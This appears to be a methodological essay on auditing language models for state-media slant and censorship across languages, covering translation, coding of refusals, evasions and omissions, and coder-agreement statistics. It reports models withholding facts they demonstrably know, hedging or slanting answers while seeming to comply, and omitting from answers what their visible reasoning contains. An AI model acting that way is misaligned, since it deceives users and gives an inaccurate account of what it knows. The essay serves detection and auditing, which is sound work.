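A model can answer the same question differently in two languages for reasons unrelated to politics. *State media control influences large language models*, a May 2026 article in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues, includes a small study of childhood vaccines. The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, how many months old a child should be for a particular dose. The models gave the American age most often. But among countries whose schedules differ from the American one, a model was more likely to give the local age if a large share of the language's speakers lived in that country. Parents there would probably welcome this difference, which can arise without government censorship.

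### Ability, training text and rules

When a model's political answers differ between languages, the first thing to check is its ability in each language. A model trained on little Khmer may misinterpret a question in it, recall fewer facts or fail to follow an instruction. Its answers will be vaguer in Khmer than in English, and a coder could easily record the vagueness as evasion. Weak ability should also affect answers about rivers and football, so control questions on such topics can expose it.

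Differences in training text are harder to separate from politics. Models draw more heavily on Chinese text when they answer in Chinese. That text differs from English text partly because the Chinese government controls the newspapers, and partly because Chinese and American writers have different interests and opinions, as they would under any government.

A company can also attach a rule to a language, for example by running a filter that has a long list of banned Russian words and no English list. This could explain why Sberbank's GigaChat gave canned refusals far more often in Russian than in English. An auditor can check for a filter on users' questions by asking in English for an answer in Russian, and in Russian for an answer in English. If the model refuses mainly when the question is in Russian, a filter on the user's text is a likely cause. If it refuses mainly when the answer must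 be in Russian, the restriction more probably applies to what the model writes.

A difference between a model's answers in two languages is not enough to show censorship, or even to show which answer is slanted. If a model praises China's legislature in Chinese and criticises it in English, either answer or both could be slanted.

The absence of a gap between languages is also weak evidence that a model isn't slanted. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o on questions about China, a judge model rated DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China 99% of the time, in English as well as in Chinese. A company could also close a gap without removing the slant by translating every question into one language before the model answers.

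### Asking about China in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues built their main language experiment from templates such as "Is LEADER a good leader?" They filled the blanks with ten leaders, seven countries and nine institutions, which gave 70 questions about China and 191 about other places. In November 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 every question in both languages.

The researchers translated the Chinese answers into English and the English answers into Chinese, then showed each pair entirely in one language or the other, so that the language of an answer wouldn't reveal the language of its prompt. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, picked the answer that reflected more positively on the leader, country or institution. On questions about China, an average of 75.3% of them picked the answer to the Chinese prompt. On the other questions, the average was 52.8%, which was no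 different from guessing.

The control result makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5's answers are simply more polite in Chinese, since its Chinese answers about Joe Biden and the German parliament would then have been more favourable too. But the average of 52.8% combines two clusters of control questions, one where most raters preferred the Chinese-prompted answer and one where most preferred the English-prompted answer. Of the 191 questions, 48 concern Russia, North Korea or their leaders, and in a later test, several models gave more favourable answers about those two countries in Chinese. Countries that Beijing has little reason to praise or attack would make better controls.

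The 75.3% figure also doesn't show how much more favourable the Chinese-prompted answers were. It could come from many slight differences in tone or from direct contradictions.

The researchers then used judge models to compare answers from four models to 828 questions about six countries. GPT-4o rated the GPT models and Claude Opus rated the Claude models. Correcting the ratings with a sample of human labels changed the results little. For questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese-prompted answer this often:

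| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

For Russia and North Korea, the figures ranged from 53.5% to 77.8%. For the UK and the US, there was no clear preference.

These results are evidence against the models' weak Chinese being the main cause of the gap. In each company's pair, the larger model had the larger gap, even though larger models generally write better Chinese. All four models are now old, but *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, an article on the political-science site Good Authority, reports a related pattern across 38 countries with GPT-5.5.

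Waight and colleagues repeated the test with real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, because few people type questions that look like templates. They took 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites and 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Again, every model they tested favoured China's leaders and institutions more in Chinese. Comparing two answers doesn't work for refusals, so they dropped 37 cases. An audit of slant therefore needs to count refusals separately.

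In a sample of 98 Chinese-language WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, users asked ChatGPT to write something in 46, often a school essay or a document for work, and sought information or an opinion in 29. An audit made up only of questions would miss writing requests, the most common use in that sample.

### How state media reaches the model

To find out whether state media could explain the gap, Waight and colleagues first looked for state media text in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with newspaper articles that followed government scripts and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with these articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions,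 the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller share, 0.2%, in another collection of Chinese web text. It counted only pages on state media's own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues also detected copies elsewhere. Only 12% of their matching documents, or about 0.2% of CulturaX's Chinese collection, came from known government or news sites, so counting by web address misses most of this material.

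OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorized the state material. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from the Chinese web, so the state material was probably in the models' training data.

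The researchers also tested whether such text can change a model's answers. They gave extra training to Llama 2, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages with the known state material removed.

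The effect of the ordinary pages suggests that some of the language gap would exist without the scripts, although censors have also shaped what remains on the Chinese web. The size of the effect may differ in commercial models, because Llama 2 was trained on the new articles last, and material used late in training tends to influence a model more.

Together, these experiments make state media a likely cause of at least part of the gap. If so, a government's control of its own press has slanted foreign models without the government demanding anything from the companies that make them.

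### Refusals in English, hedged answers in Chinese

A count of refusals can also mislead because a model may withhold help in one form in English and another in Chinese. Liu and colleagues ran their experiment on petitions, strikes and opinion pieces in English, then repeated it in Chinese. They found that the four Chinese models gave only hedged, partial help in about 2% of their answers to political requests in English and about 23% in Chinese.

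The table shows how much more often the models withheld help when a request concerned China rather than a foreign democracy, in percentage points:

| What counts as withholding help | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusals | 62 | 18 |
| Open refusals and hedged partial answers | 62 | 32 |

For these models, the gap between China and other countries is 44 points smaller in Chinese than in English if an auditor counts only refusals, but only 30 points smaller if hedged answers count too. That 30-point difference could mean that the models restrict answers about China less in Chinese, or that they restrict answers about other countries more. To tell these apart, an auditor should publish the rate for each country in each language as well as the gap.

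The hedged answers were disproportionately about China. Including them only slightly reduced the effect of asking for help with organising others, from 30 points to 27.

These additional answers gave part of the help with heavy qualifications, so not all of them are evasions, and a user might find some of them useful. Replies that only sent the user to official channels already counted as refusals. The Chinese-language coding is also preliminary. In English, a final review of disputed labels raised the gap between China and foreign democracies from 59 to 62 points, so the Chinese-language figures could shift by a few points too.

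### What chatbots cite in each language

The language of a question can also affect a chatbot's answer by influencing which pages its web search finds. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, examined real users' questions to AI search tools, about 40% of which were not in English. When people asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's news outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English did, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations to Chinese state media.

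This is weak evidence of bias because the questions were not matched. Someone writing in Russian is more likely to ask about a regional governor or a pension rule, which Russian state outlets cover and English-language ones mostly ignore. Carragher also concedes that statistical claims based on this collection are hard to defend.

For questions in a country's own language, the tools gave state-controlled outlets 1.01 times the share of citations that their web traffic would predict, but gave commercial outlets with similar traffic only 0.61 times theirs. The tools may therefore not have favoured state media. The imbalance comes mainly from how rarely they cited commercial outlets, perhaps because more of these outlets charge readers or block AI companies from collecting their pages.

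The sources a model consults can still change its answer. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English, so asking in English doesn't remove the influence of foreign state media. An auditor can measure the effect of search by asking matched questions in each language with search on and off.

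### Translating the prompts

A poor translation can by itself make a model's answers differ between languages. Two people should translate every prompt independently, then compare their versions and agree on a final wording with a third person who knows the subject. If two wordings are equally defensible, both are worth testing. If a model refuses 30% of the prompts in one Turkish version and 38% in another, a 10-point gap between Turkish and English is weak evidence of a difference between the languages, because changing the translation alone can move the rate by 8 points.

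A native speaker who follows the country's politics should then check the connotations. Russian has two prepositions for "in Ukraine", a distinction English lacks, and the choice can suggest whether the writer sees Ukraine as a sovereign state. China's constitution calls the country a "people's democratic dictatorship". Its word for dictatorship, *zhuanzheng*, is respectable in official texts, while the usual word for a dictator's rule, *ducai*, is hostile. Waight and colleagues combined the two in their Chinese prompts about dictatorship, which keeps the hostile meaning. If they had used *zhuanzheng* alone, a model that answered "yes" might have been repeating the official description.

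Real users' questions are even harder to translate. In one Chinese query in WildChat, a user asks whether having too many "public intellectuals" would cause harm "like Qin Hui". The Chinese short form for "public intellectuals" is often an insult, while the English term is usually a compliment. Qin Hui was a twelfth-century official whose name is synonymous with treason, but a model reading an English translation could mistake him for a modern historian whose name is spelled the same way in Latin letters.

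Back-translation is a useful check on the final version. A translator who hasn't seen the original translates the prompt back into the source language. This catches missing phrases and dropped negatives, but it often misses differences in connotation. For example, both Chinese words for dictatorship come back as "dictatorship". A skilled translator may also fix a clumsy sentence without noticing, which hides the fault.

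Waight and colleagues used automated back-translation to choose the languages for their 37-country study. GPT-4o translated 108 prompts into each language and back, and software scored how close each result was in meaning to the original. This is an easy way to find languages that a model handles badly. It can miss an error if the model makes the same mistake in both directions, and a changed political term may barely affect the score.

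If every prompt is written in English first, the translations are likely to sound foreign. An auditor comparing English and Turkish can avoid this by writing half the prompts in Turkish first.

### A third language and tests of ability

When a model answers differently in two languages, a third language helps show which one is unusual. Liu and colleagues had one set of prompts professionally translated into French as well as Chinese, to separate effects specific to Chinese from effects of any language other than English. If a model gives similar answers in English and French but different ones in Chinese, the cause is probably specific to Chinese. If the English answers differ from the other two, the model may simply be better at English, or its English training text may be slanted.

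French is a poor control for languages in which the model is weak, because most models write French well. For Belarusian or Khmer, the auditor needs another language with little text online, but state media can supply a large share of that text too. Li and colleagues found that 7.8% of web pages in Belarusian and 6.8% in Khmer come from state media, mostly from outlets whose content the state controls. Māori and Scottish Gaelic have similar shares (6.8% and 6.4%), but those pages come from editorially independent public broadcasters. These two languages would make better controls if the model writes them about as well as the language under test.

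The auditor also needs capability questions in each language. Some should ask for non-political facts about the same country, and others can be placebos, such as a request for an opinion piece about a library. A classification task also shows whether the model understood a prompt. When Liu and colleagues set one in Chinese, all four Chinese models sorted every apolitical prompt correctly, so poor Chinese is an unlikely reason for the models' hedged answers.

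Suppose a model answers 95% of non-political questions correctly in English and 80% in Kazakh, but 90% and 45% of questions about protests. Weaker Kazakh could explain about 15 points of the 45-point gap on protests, leaving 30 unexplained. This estimate is rough, and it fails if the non-political questions are much easier than the protest questions. A small protest is more obscure than a country's longest river, so a question about a minor football club would be a fairer comparison than one about the river.

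### Scripts, dialects and shared languages

Even a single language may need several versions of each prompt. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted articles from the mainland, its answers in traditional characters also became more favourable to China's government. The effect was smaller in Japanese and even smaller in Korean, which share fewer characters with simplified Chinese. So asking in traditional characters doesn't avoid the influence of mainland text. An auditor can use software to change only the script of a question, then test a second version with Taiwanese vocabulary to see whether the wording also matters.

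Serbian also has two scripts. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supplied a larger share of pages in Latin script (7.0%) than in Cyrillic (5.1%), even though Cyrillic is the official script.

A large share of state media in a language doesn't show which state produced it. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supply 17.8% of web pages in Uyghur, the highest share they found in any language. Their list of state-controlled outlets includes Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster that has published in Uyghur and reported on the mass detentions in Xinjiang. Some of the state media in Uyghur may therefore be text that China blocks.

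Languages shared by many countries cause the same problem on a larger scale. About 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so when a model is more favourable to China in Chinese, it is reasonable to consider the Chinese government's influence. But Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, and an answer in Arabic may draw on text from Egypt, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, whose governments often disagree. If a model praises Egypt's president more in Arabic than in English, the auditor should make the same comparison for other Arab leaders. A similar difference for all of them would suggest a general difference between Arabic and English text. If the difference appears only for Egypt's president, Egyptian media are a more likely cause, though not the only possible one.

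Dialects can narrow the search, because most Arabic news is in the standard language, while people chat in Egyptian, Moroccan or Gulf dialects. But a question in Egyptian dialect also suggests that the user lives in Egypt, and the model may be less fluent in the dialect. The auditor can separate these effects by asking the question in standard Arabic and adding that the user lives in Cairo. If the answer changes as much as it did with the dialect, the model is probably responding to the user's location.

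## Sorting answers into categories

An audit's refusal rate depends partly on what its coders call a refusal. *Refusal Steering* (2025) uses a judge model with twelve categories of refusal, and also counts answers that repeat a government's position or leave out information as refusals. It is safer to give each kind of answer its own code, because an auditor can combine codes later but would have to reread the answers to split one.

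### Seven codes

| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No answer or service block | No answer from the model arrives | DeepSeek's API returns the error "Content Exists Risk" |
| Open refusal | The model declines and doesn't supply what the user asked for | Llama 4 Maverick replies "I can't help with that" |
| Evasion | The model neither declines nor does the task | A "satirical" limerick contains no criticism |
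| Omission | The model does the task but leaves out a key fact | An account of Beijing in June 1989 never mentions the shooting |
| False statement | The answer contradicts an established fact | A biography turns a Chinese dissident into a Japanese scientist |
| Slanted answer | The model treats one government more favourably than the facts justify | The model repeats official talking points about Tiananmen but writes neutral history about a comparable American event |
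| Full answer | The model does the task and none of the other codes applies | An accurate flyer criticises the leader the user named |

An answer can have only one of the first three codes, but omission, falsehood and slant can occur together. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports a human review of 128 Chinese-language answers from four small models, in which each answer could receive several codes. Of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 94% contained propaganda, 22% contained wrong facts and 12% were evasive. With only one code per answer, the reviewers would have had to leave out either the propaganda or the errors whenever both appeared.

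An evasion can also contain false or slanted material, for example when a model responds to a question about a protest by praising the government's economic record. But coders should look for omissions only in answers that attempt the task, because a refusal leaves out everything.

Each rule leaves some cases unsettled. An empty reply, for example, could be a block or a broken connection. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 topics and got the error message four times and a blank reply eight times. It counted all 12 as hard refusals, a rate of 1.9%. Counting only the error messages would have given 0.6%. The Oversight Board instead treated its 476 failed requests as missing data. These were connection, capacity and rate-limit errors that remained after several retries and showed no significant pattern. The Board had also switched off the services' extra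 filters, which made a deliberate block less likely. An auditor who leaves the filters on should resend any prompt that gets a blank reply, and record a block only if it keeps failing while control questions get through.

Responses are hard to classify when a model's stated position doesn't match the help it gives. A model may say it can't take sides and then write the requested flyer anyway. This counts as an answer because the user gets the flyer. A model can also withhold help without saying so. When Liu and colleagues asked Kimi for help with a petition in a Canadian city, it offered a practical plan. For Chinese cities, it told the user that citizens may express opinions in accordance with the law, and pointed to official channels. Liu and colleagues treat this as a refusal, but under the rules above it is an evasion because the model never openly declined.

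Disagreement is a borderline case of evasion. If a user asks for an argument that violence against a government is justified, and the model argues that it isn't, the model has engaged with the question but hasn't written what the user wanted. Disagreements and balanced answers to yes-or-no questions each need their own subcode, so that readers can remove either from the total.

The usual problem with coding omissions is that short answers leave out more. Coders can reduce this problem by counting only omissions that would mislead the reader, and by checking whether the model's short answers about similar events elsewhere leave out the same kinds of facts.

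A false statement is hard to code when the model attributes it to someone else. "China says the camps in Xinjiang were training centres" accurately reports China's position. The false-statement code should apply only when the model makes the claim itself. However, if the answer gives no other account of the camps, it omits information and is probably slanted.

An accurate account of a massacre isn't slanted just because it reflects badly on the government that ordered it. The best check for slant is to compare answers on matched subjects. Frank paired Tiananmen with Kent State, the Ohio university where soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives a judge model two answers, one on a topic associated with the left and one on a topic associated with the right. The judge scores the difference in treatment from 0 to 2 and records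 its direction. A cross-national audit could compare topics associated with two countries instead. But the judge's list of warning signs includes cherry-picked facts and missing background, so the same missing fact can count as both an omission and a slant. Auditors should therefore report the two codes side by side and not add them up.

An answer that includes a warning, such as a note that protesters could face arrest, still counts as full if the requested flyer is complete. Coders can record the warning separately. If caveats have replaced part of the help, the answer belongs with the hedged, partial answers that Liu and colleagues often found in Chinese.

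### What the Oversight Board counted as a refusal

The Oversight Board's audit of July 2026 shows how much a single code can contain. The Board sorted the answers to all seven kinds of request into two groups, refusals and fulfilled requests. Every request had its own criteria. An open refusal always counted, and so did the following:

| Request | Also a refusal under the Board's criteria | Code in the scheme above |
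|---|---|---|
| Flyer criticising the target | A flyer that is neutral or praises the target | Evasion |
| Limerick satirising the target | A limerick that is neutral or full of praise, without one negative trait or action | Evasion |
| Yes-or-no opinion (three versions) | Roughly equal reasons on both sides, with no final yes or no | Evasion (balanced answer) |
| Argument that violence is justified | A statement that violence can't be justified | Evasion (disagreement) |
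| Limerick depicting or endorsing violence | A limerick with no violent act, even a cartoonish one | Evasion |

These criteria all depend on whether the model did the specific task, so people and automatic classifiers can apply them consistently. They also identify cases where a model agrees to write satire but produces a compliment, which a search for the word "sorry" would miss.

The drawback is that the same code means different things for different tasks. A neutral limerick withholds the criticism the user wanted, but a balanced answer to a yes-or-no question may still be informative.

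The table adds odds ratios to the Board's refusal rates for the three tasks. Each ratio compares the odds of refusal for restrictive and permissive jurisdictions, after allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the confidence interval is in brackets.

| Task | Permissive | Restrictive | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical material | 14% | 34% | 8.63 (2.75–27.10) |
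| Opinions | 41% | 41% | 0.88 (0.43–1.80) |
| Violent content | 94% | 92% | 1.25 (0.94–1.64) |

The estimate for critical material is imprecise, but even the low end of its interval is a large difference. The interval for opinions is wide enough to include a substantial gap in either direction, so the identical percentages are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they seem.

The two figures for violent content differ only slightly and may be swapped. The odds ratio is above 1, which points to more refusals for restrictive jurisdictions. Grok 4 Fast, the only model with a sizeable gap on this task, also refused more often for restrictive jurisdictions (89%) than for permissive ones (61%).

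### Recoding the balanced answers

The opinion result would mean something different if balanced answers counted as compliance. Suppose the 41% had been made up like this:

| | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusals | 10% | 25% |
| Balanced answers | 31% | 16% |
| Refusals under the Board's criteria | 41% | 41% |

After recoding, the refusal rates would be 10% and 25%, and the opinion questions would show a gap much like the one for flyers and limericks. If models had given the same share of balanced answers for both groups, recoding would lower both rates equally and there would still be no gap. The Board's published rates combine the two kinds of answer, so they fit either case.

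The 41% therefore measures how often models declined to take a side, not how often they gave users no information. Recoding would probably also change the models' ranking. Refusal rates would fall for the Claude models, which often responded to opinion questions with facts or several perspectives, but would barely change for Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models, which almost always gave an opinion.

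The Board then analysed which governments the models favoured, using only answers with a clear yes or no. This excluded most answers from models that tended to give both sides, so the result gives little information about those models. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast accounted for most of the difference in answers about whether to support a government. Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models accounted for most of the difference in answers about whether to protest.

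When the government was restrictive, models were less likely to recommend supporting it and also less likely to recommend protesting against it. The Board coded the first difference as unfavourable to the government and the second as favourable. If both questions measured approval of the government, the differences should point in the same direction. This is further evidence that "no" to a protest often expresses concern for the protester. It would be better to code the literal answer and the reason given for it, and to use "favourable" only for answers that praise the government.

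Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had models write short essays on 62 political propositions. A judge model rated each essay on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with neutral as the midpoint. They treated refusals separately. An auditor could use a scale like this to see whether a model is neutral about every government or only about some.

### Finding evasions, omissions and slant

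The easiest way to code answers is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or to flag unusually short replies. Pan and Xu's rule combined the two and worked well for questions that ask for information, but it would work less well on other tasks. A minimum length suited to essays would flag every limerick, because limericks have only five lines. A phrase search would record a protest flyer as a refusal if it began "Sorry, Mr President, we can't stay silent". A more serious error is to miss censorship in a fluent answer that is full of official talking points but contains none of the phrases.

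Frank's results for Alibaba's Qwen models illustrate that risk. On 16 Chinese-language prompts, Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, refused four times, and Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026, never refused. A judge model rated the slant of the answers they did give at 4.83 and 5.00 out of 5, respectively. Anyone counting only refusals would have concluded that Qwen's restrictions had disappeared.

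Frank goes further and argues that slanted answers have replaced refusals in this family of models, but the evidence for a trend is thin. The older Qwen2.5-7B refused only once and already scored 4.33 for slant. Refusals then rose to four with Qwen3-8B and fell to zero with Qwen3.5-4B. If those four refusals had been scattered at random over the two models' 32 answers, all four would have fallen on the same model about one time in ten. The larger Qwen3.5-9B also had no counted refusals, but the judge tagged two of its 16 answers, both short censorship scripts, as resembling refusals.

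Frank's judge scored neutral answers 1, pure propaganda 5 and refusals 0. Frank left out the zeros when calculating average slant. Otherwise, a model that refused half the questions and answered the rest with pure propaganda would have averaged 2.5, which on this scale is close to a balanced answer with a mild lean.

For questions with a definite answer, coders can use an answer key that lists the correct answer, acceptable variants and common false answers. A human reviews any answer that matches none of these. This works for dates, offices and court verdicts. It works less well for a death toll that historians dispute, where the key should accept a range of figures and require the model to mention the disagreement.

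Detecting omissions requires a list of key facts to check answers against. In the most detailed example, Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions about subjects censored in China and matched them with more than 1,500 facts. To build the list, they asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times, broke the answers into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times and used a different model to verify them. For a question about symbols of the Tiananmen protests, the facts included candles, the Goddess of Democracy and Tank Man. A judge model first classified whether an answer was a refusal. If it wasn't, the judge marked each fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted.

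The three-way marking is the most useful part of this design because it distinguishes omissions from false statements. With a simple accuracy score, an answer that leaves out the army would get the same low mark as one that denies the army was there.

The list has two weaknesses as a test of omission. It is based on what one American model tends to mention, so a good answer that chooses different facts will appear incomplete. It is also long, at roughly 17 facts per question, so a clear answer that includes five of them would seem to omit about 70%. Casademunt and colleagues partly dealt with this by coding GPT-4.1 mini's own answers in the same way, which shows how much of the list a model without these restrictions normally covers. For an audit, I would lean towards using fewer facts, chosen from several sources by people who know the subject and fixed before anyone reads the answers.

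Casademunt and colleagues began with 960 questions and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. The remaining questions are a good test of whether a model hides facts, but the resulting percentages don't show how often it does so in ordinary use.

Counting omitted praise and omitted criticism separately helps distinguish a slanted model from a terse one. Noels and colleagues did this for models' descriptions of political figures. In Spanish, on points related to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, Llama 3.2 left out 32% of widely reported accusations against people born in China and 30% of the praise. Its omission rates were high for nearly every region, so its answers were probably just terse. Claude left out 5% of the accusations and 26% of the praise for the same group, which looks more like a tilt against them. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 19 accusations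 and 50 items of praise to omit, so the difference justifies a closer look at Claude's answers but isn't yet a finding.

### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so auditors can examine both the reasoning and the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* used this reasoning to look for omissions by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives material censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one. They added 20 baseline topics, such as global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

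Apart from the 12 topics that produced no answer, the reasoning always contained at least one keyword from the prompt. The researchers then calculated how many of those keywords survived:

relevance score = 100 × (prompt keywords in the answer) / (prompt keywords in the reasoning)

If four keywords appear in the reasoning and one in the answer, the score is 25. In 72 cases, about 11% of the topics, the score was 0, meaning the model reasoned about the subject but its answer contained none of the keywords. These cases were most common for legal institutions, politics and history. No baseline answer scored 0, and baseline scores were higher overall.

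The baseline of 20 answers is too small to be strong evidence. Even if 11% of answers on harmless topics scored 0, a sample of that size would contain none of them about one time in ten. The sensitive prompts also mentioned China while the baseline prompts did not, so the two sets differ in country as well as sensitivity. A keyword count will also misjudge an answer that discusses the right subject in different words. Human coders could read the 72 answers to determine which ones are off topic.

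The researchers also tried to reconstruct the answer R1 should have given. They sent R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, as a new prompt, and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. Words meaning "comment", "objective" and "suggestion" often appeared in V3's replies but not in R1's answers, and the researchers concluded that R1 avoids evaluation and analysis. A simpler explanation is that V3, which received the reasoning with no instructions, may have reviewed it, and reviews often contain such words. The comparison would also miss any facts that both models leave out.

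Visible reasoning is text that the model has learned to produce, and in any study of this kind it may not show what led to the answer. R1 could list the facts about a protest in its reasoning and then answer with a slogan, for reasons that the text doesn't show. Comparing the reasoning with the answer gives good evidence that the model could state those facts, but weak evidence of why it left them out. Coders should therefore classify the final answer on its own, as the Oversight Board did, and record the reasoning separately.

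### Withholding and not knowing

A model may have more information than it gave the user if its reasoning contains a fact that its answer omits, or if it answers well in another language. Frank found that GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, refused questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Lack of information can't explain those refusals, because the model gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English prompts on sensitive subjects, including Tiananmen.

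Rewording a refused request can also help show whether the model was able to fulfil it. Liu and colleagues used software to rephrase refused requests, with up to 64 attempts each. In a preliminary analysis, the Chinese models eventually complied with 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused.

With an open-weight model, researchers can also test whether the model knows the facts it leaves out. Casademunt and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on examples of honesty unrelated to China. Over ten answers per question, the share of key facts it revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The training contained none of those facts, so the model must already have known them. The researchers also showed censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models spotted the false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did.

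These methods can produce false positives, because a model pressed for an answer may guess. As a control, researchers can ask about an invented protest in the same way. If the model gives a date and a death toll for it, the model's details about real events need checking against the list of key facts. Coders can then mark each withheld fact as "known" or "not shown to be known", rather than "unknown", because ignorance is hard to prove.

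### Recording a model's reasons

Models often explain their refusals, and the explanations are worth coding separately as law, danger to someone, company policy or neutrality, lack of knowledge, or no reason given. A refusal can receive more than one code. When DeepSeek-V3 declined to write a flyer about the Saudi government, it cited Saudi law, the safety of people associated with the flyer, and norms against interference in other states.

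Coders should record the reasons given in a refusal, but not treat them as its cause. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, and one refusal included the explanation that it does not produce protest flyers or attack world leaders. It wrote the other two flyers and all five about Donald Trump, so a general rule against protest flyers can't explain the refusals.

The reasons are still worth coding because users read them and may believe them. A user who is told that a model never criticises world leaders has no reason to suspect unequal treatment. The auditor can also test whether a stated reason predicts the model's other answers. If the model cites danger to protesters, the auditor can repeat the request for a protest in Brisbane, where the flyer is legal. If it cites a rule about heads of state, the auditor can count how often it breaks that rule for other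 leaders.

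## Coder agreement and coder bias

Careful coding rules are of little use if two people apply them differently. The simplest check is percent agreement, the share of answers that two coders code the same way. But high agreement can be misleading. If a model almost never refuses, two coders who mark every answer "not a refusal" without reading it will agree 100% of the time.

### Measuring agreement

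Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agree. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each coder assigned codes at random but used each code as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

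The Oversight Board published enough detail to calculate kappa for its automatic classifiers, which it compared with human labels on 390 answers:

| | Classifier: refusal | Classifier: no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: refusal | 201 | 5 |
| Humans: no refusal | 5 | 179 |

The two coders agree on 380 answers, so pₒ is 0.974. Each coded 206 answers (52.8%) as refusals. By chance, both would say "refusal" 0.528² = 27.9% of the time and "no refusal" 0.472² = 22.3% of the time, so pₑ is 0.502. Kappa is therefore (0.974 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.95.

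The same ten disagreements would matter more if refusals were rare. Suppose two coders agree on 10 refusals and 370 other answers, and each marks 5 more answers as refusals that the other does not. Percent agreement is still 97.4%, but kappa falls to 0.65 because each coder found 15 refusals and they agree on only 10. Many American models refuse at most a few per cent of political questions, so auditors of these models should publish kappa or, preferably, the full table of both coders' labels.

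Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the codes were shuffled among the answers. Alpha can handle more than two coders and answers that some coders skipped. This suited the Board, which drew two reviewers for each answer from a pool of seven. The Board's alpha of 0.964 implies that the reviewers disagreed on about seven of the 390 answers.

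Alpha also works for ordered scales. On a five-point scale of slant, an auditor can weight each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. Ratings of 4 and 5 then have a weight of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 have a weight of 16. Ordinary kappa would treat both disagreements the same.

Coders may agree often partly because they have discussed how to apply the criteria. The Board's team met to settle disagreements and refined its criteria while labelling the answers used to build the classifiers. Someone with only the written criteria might agree with the team less often. An auditor can test this by asking a person who had no part in writing the criteria to label a sample of the answers with them, then comparing those labels with the team's.

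### Correcting a refusal rate for known errors

Once an auditor knows how often a classifier makes mistakes, it is possible to correct the refusal rate. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the classifier catches, which was 201 of 206 for the Board, or 97.6%. Specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone, 179 of 184, or 97.3%. The observed rate consists of the refusals it catches plus its false alarms:

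observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Board's classifiers labeled 34% of responses to requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries as refusals, compared with 14% for permissive countries. If the error rates are the same for both groups, the formula corrects these rates to about 33% and 12%. The gap grows from 20 points to 21 because equal error rates make the two groups look more alike than they are.

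However, error rates averaged over all seven of the Board's tasks may not apply to these two. The classifiers found no refusals in Grok 4 Fast's answers to roughly 400 requests for flyers and limericks. At a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, they would have wrongly marked about 11 of those answers as refusals. The formula would give Grok a true refusal rate of −3%, which is impossible. So the classifiers made fewer false alarms on these tasks, at least for Grok, and lowering 14% to 12% probably overcorrects.

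The Board reports no significant link between the errors and particular models, countries or tasks, but with only ten errors, a real link would probably have gone undetected. If the classifiers made mistakes twice as often for restrictive countries, about seven of the ten errors would be expected to involve those countries. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen about a third of the time even if the error rates were equal.

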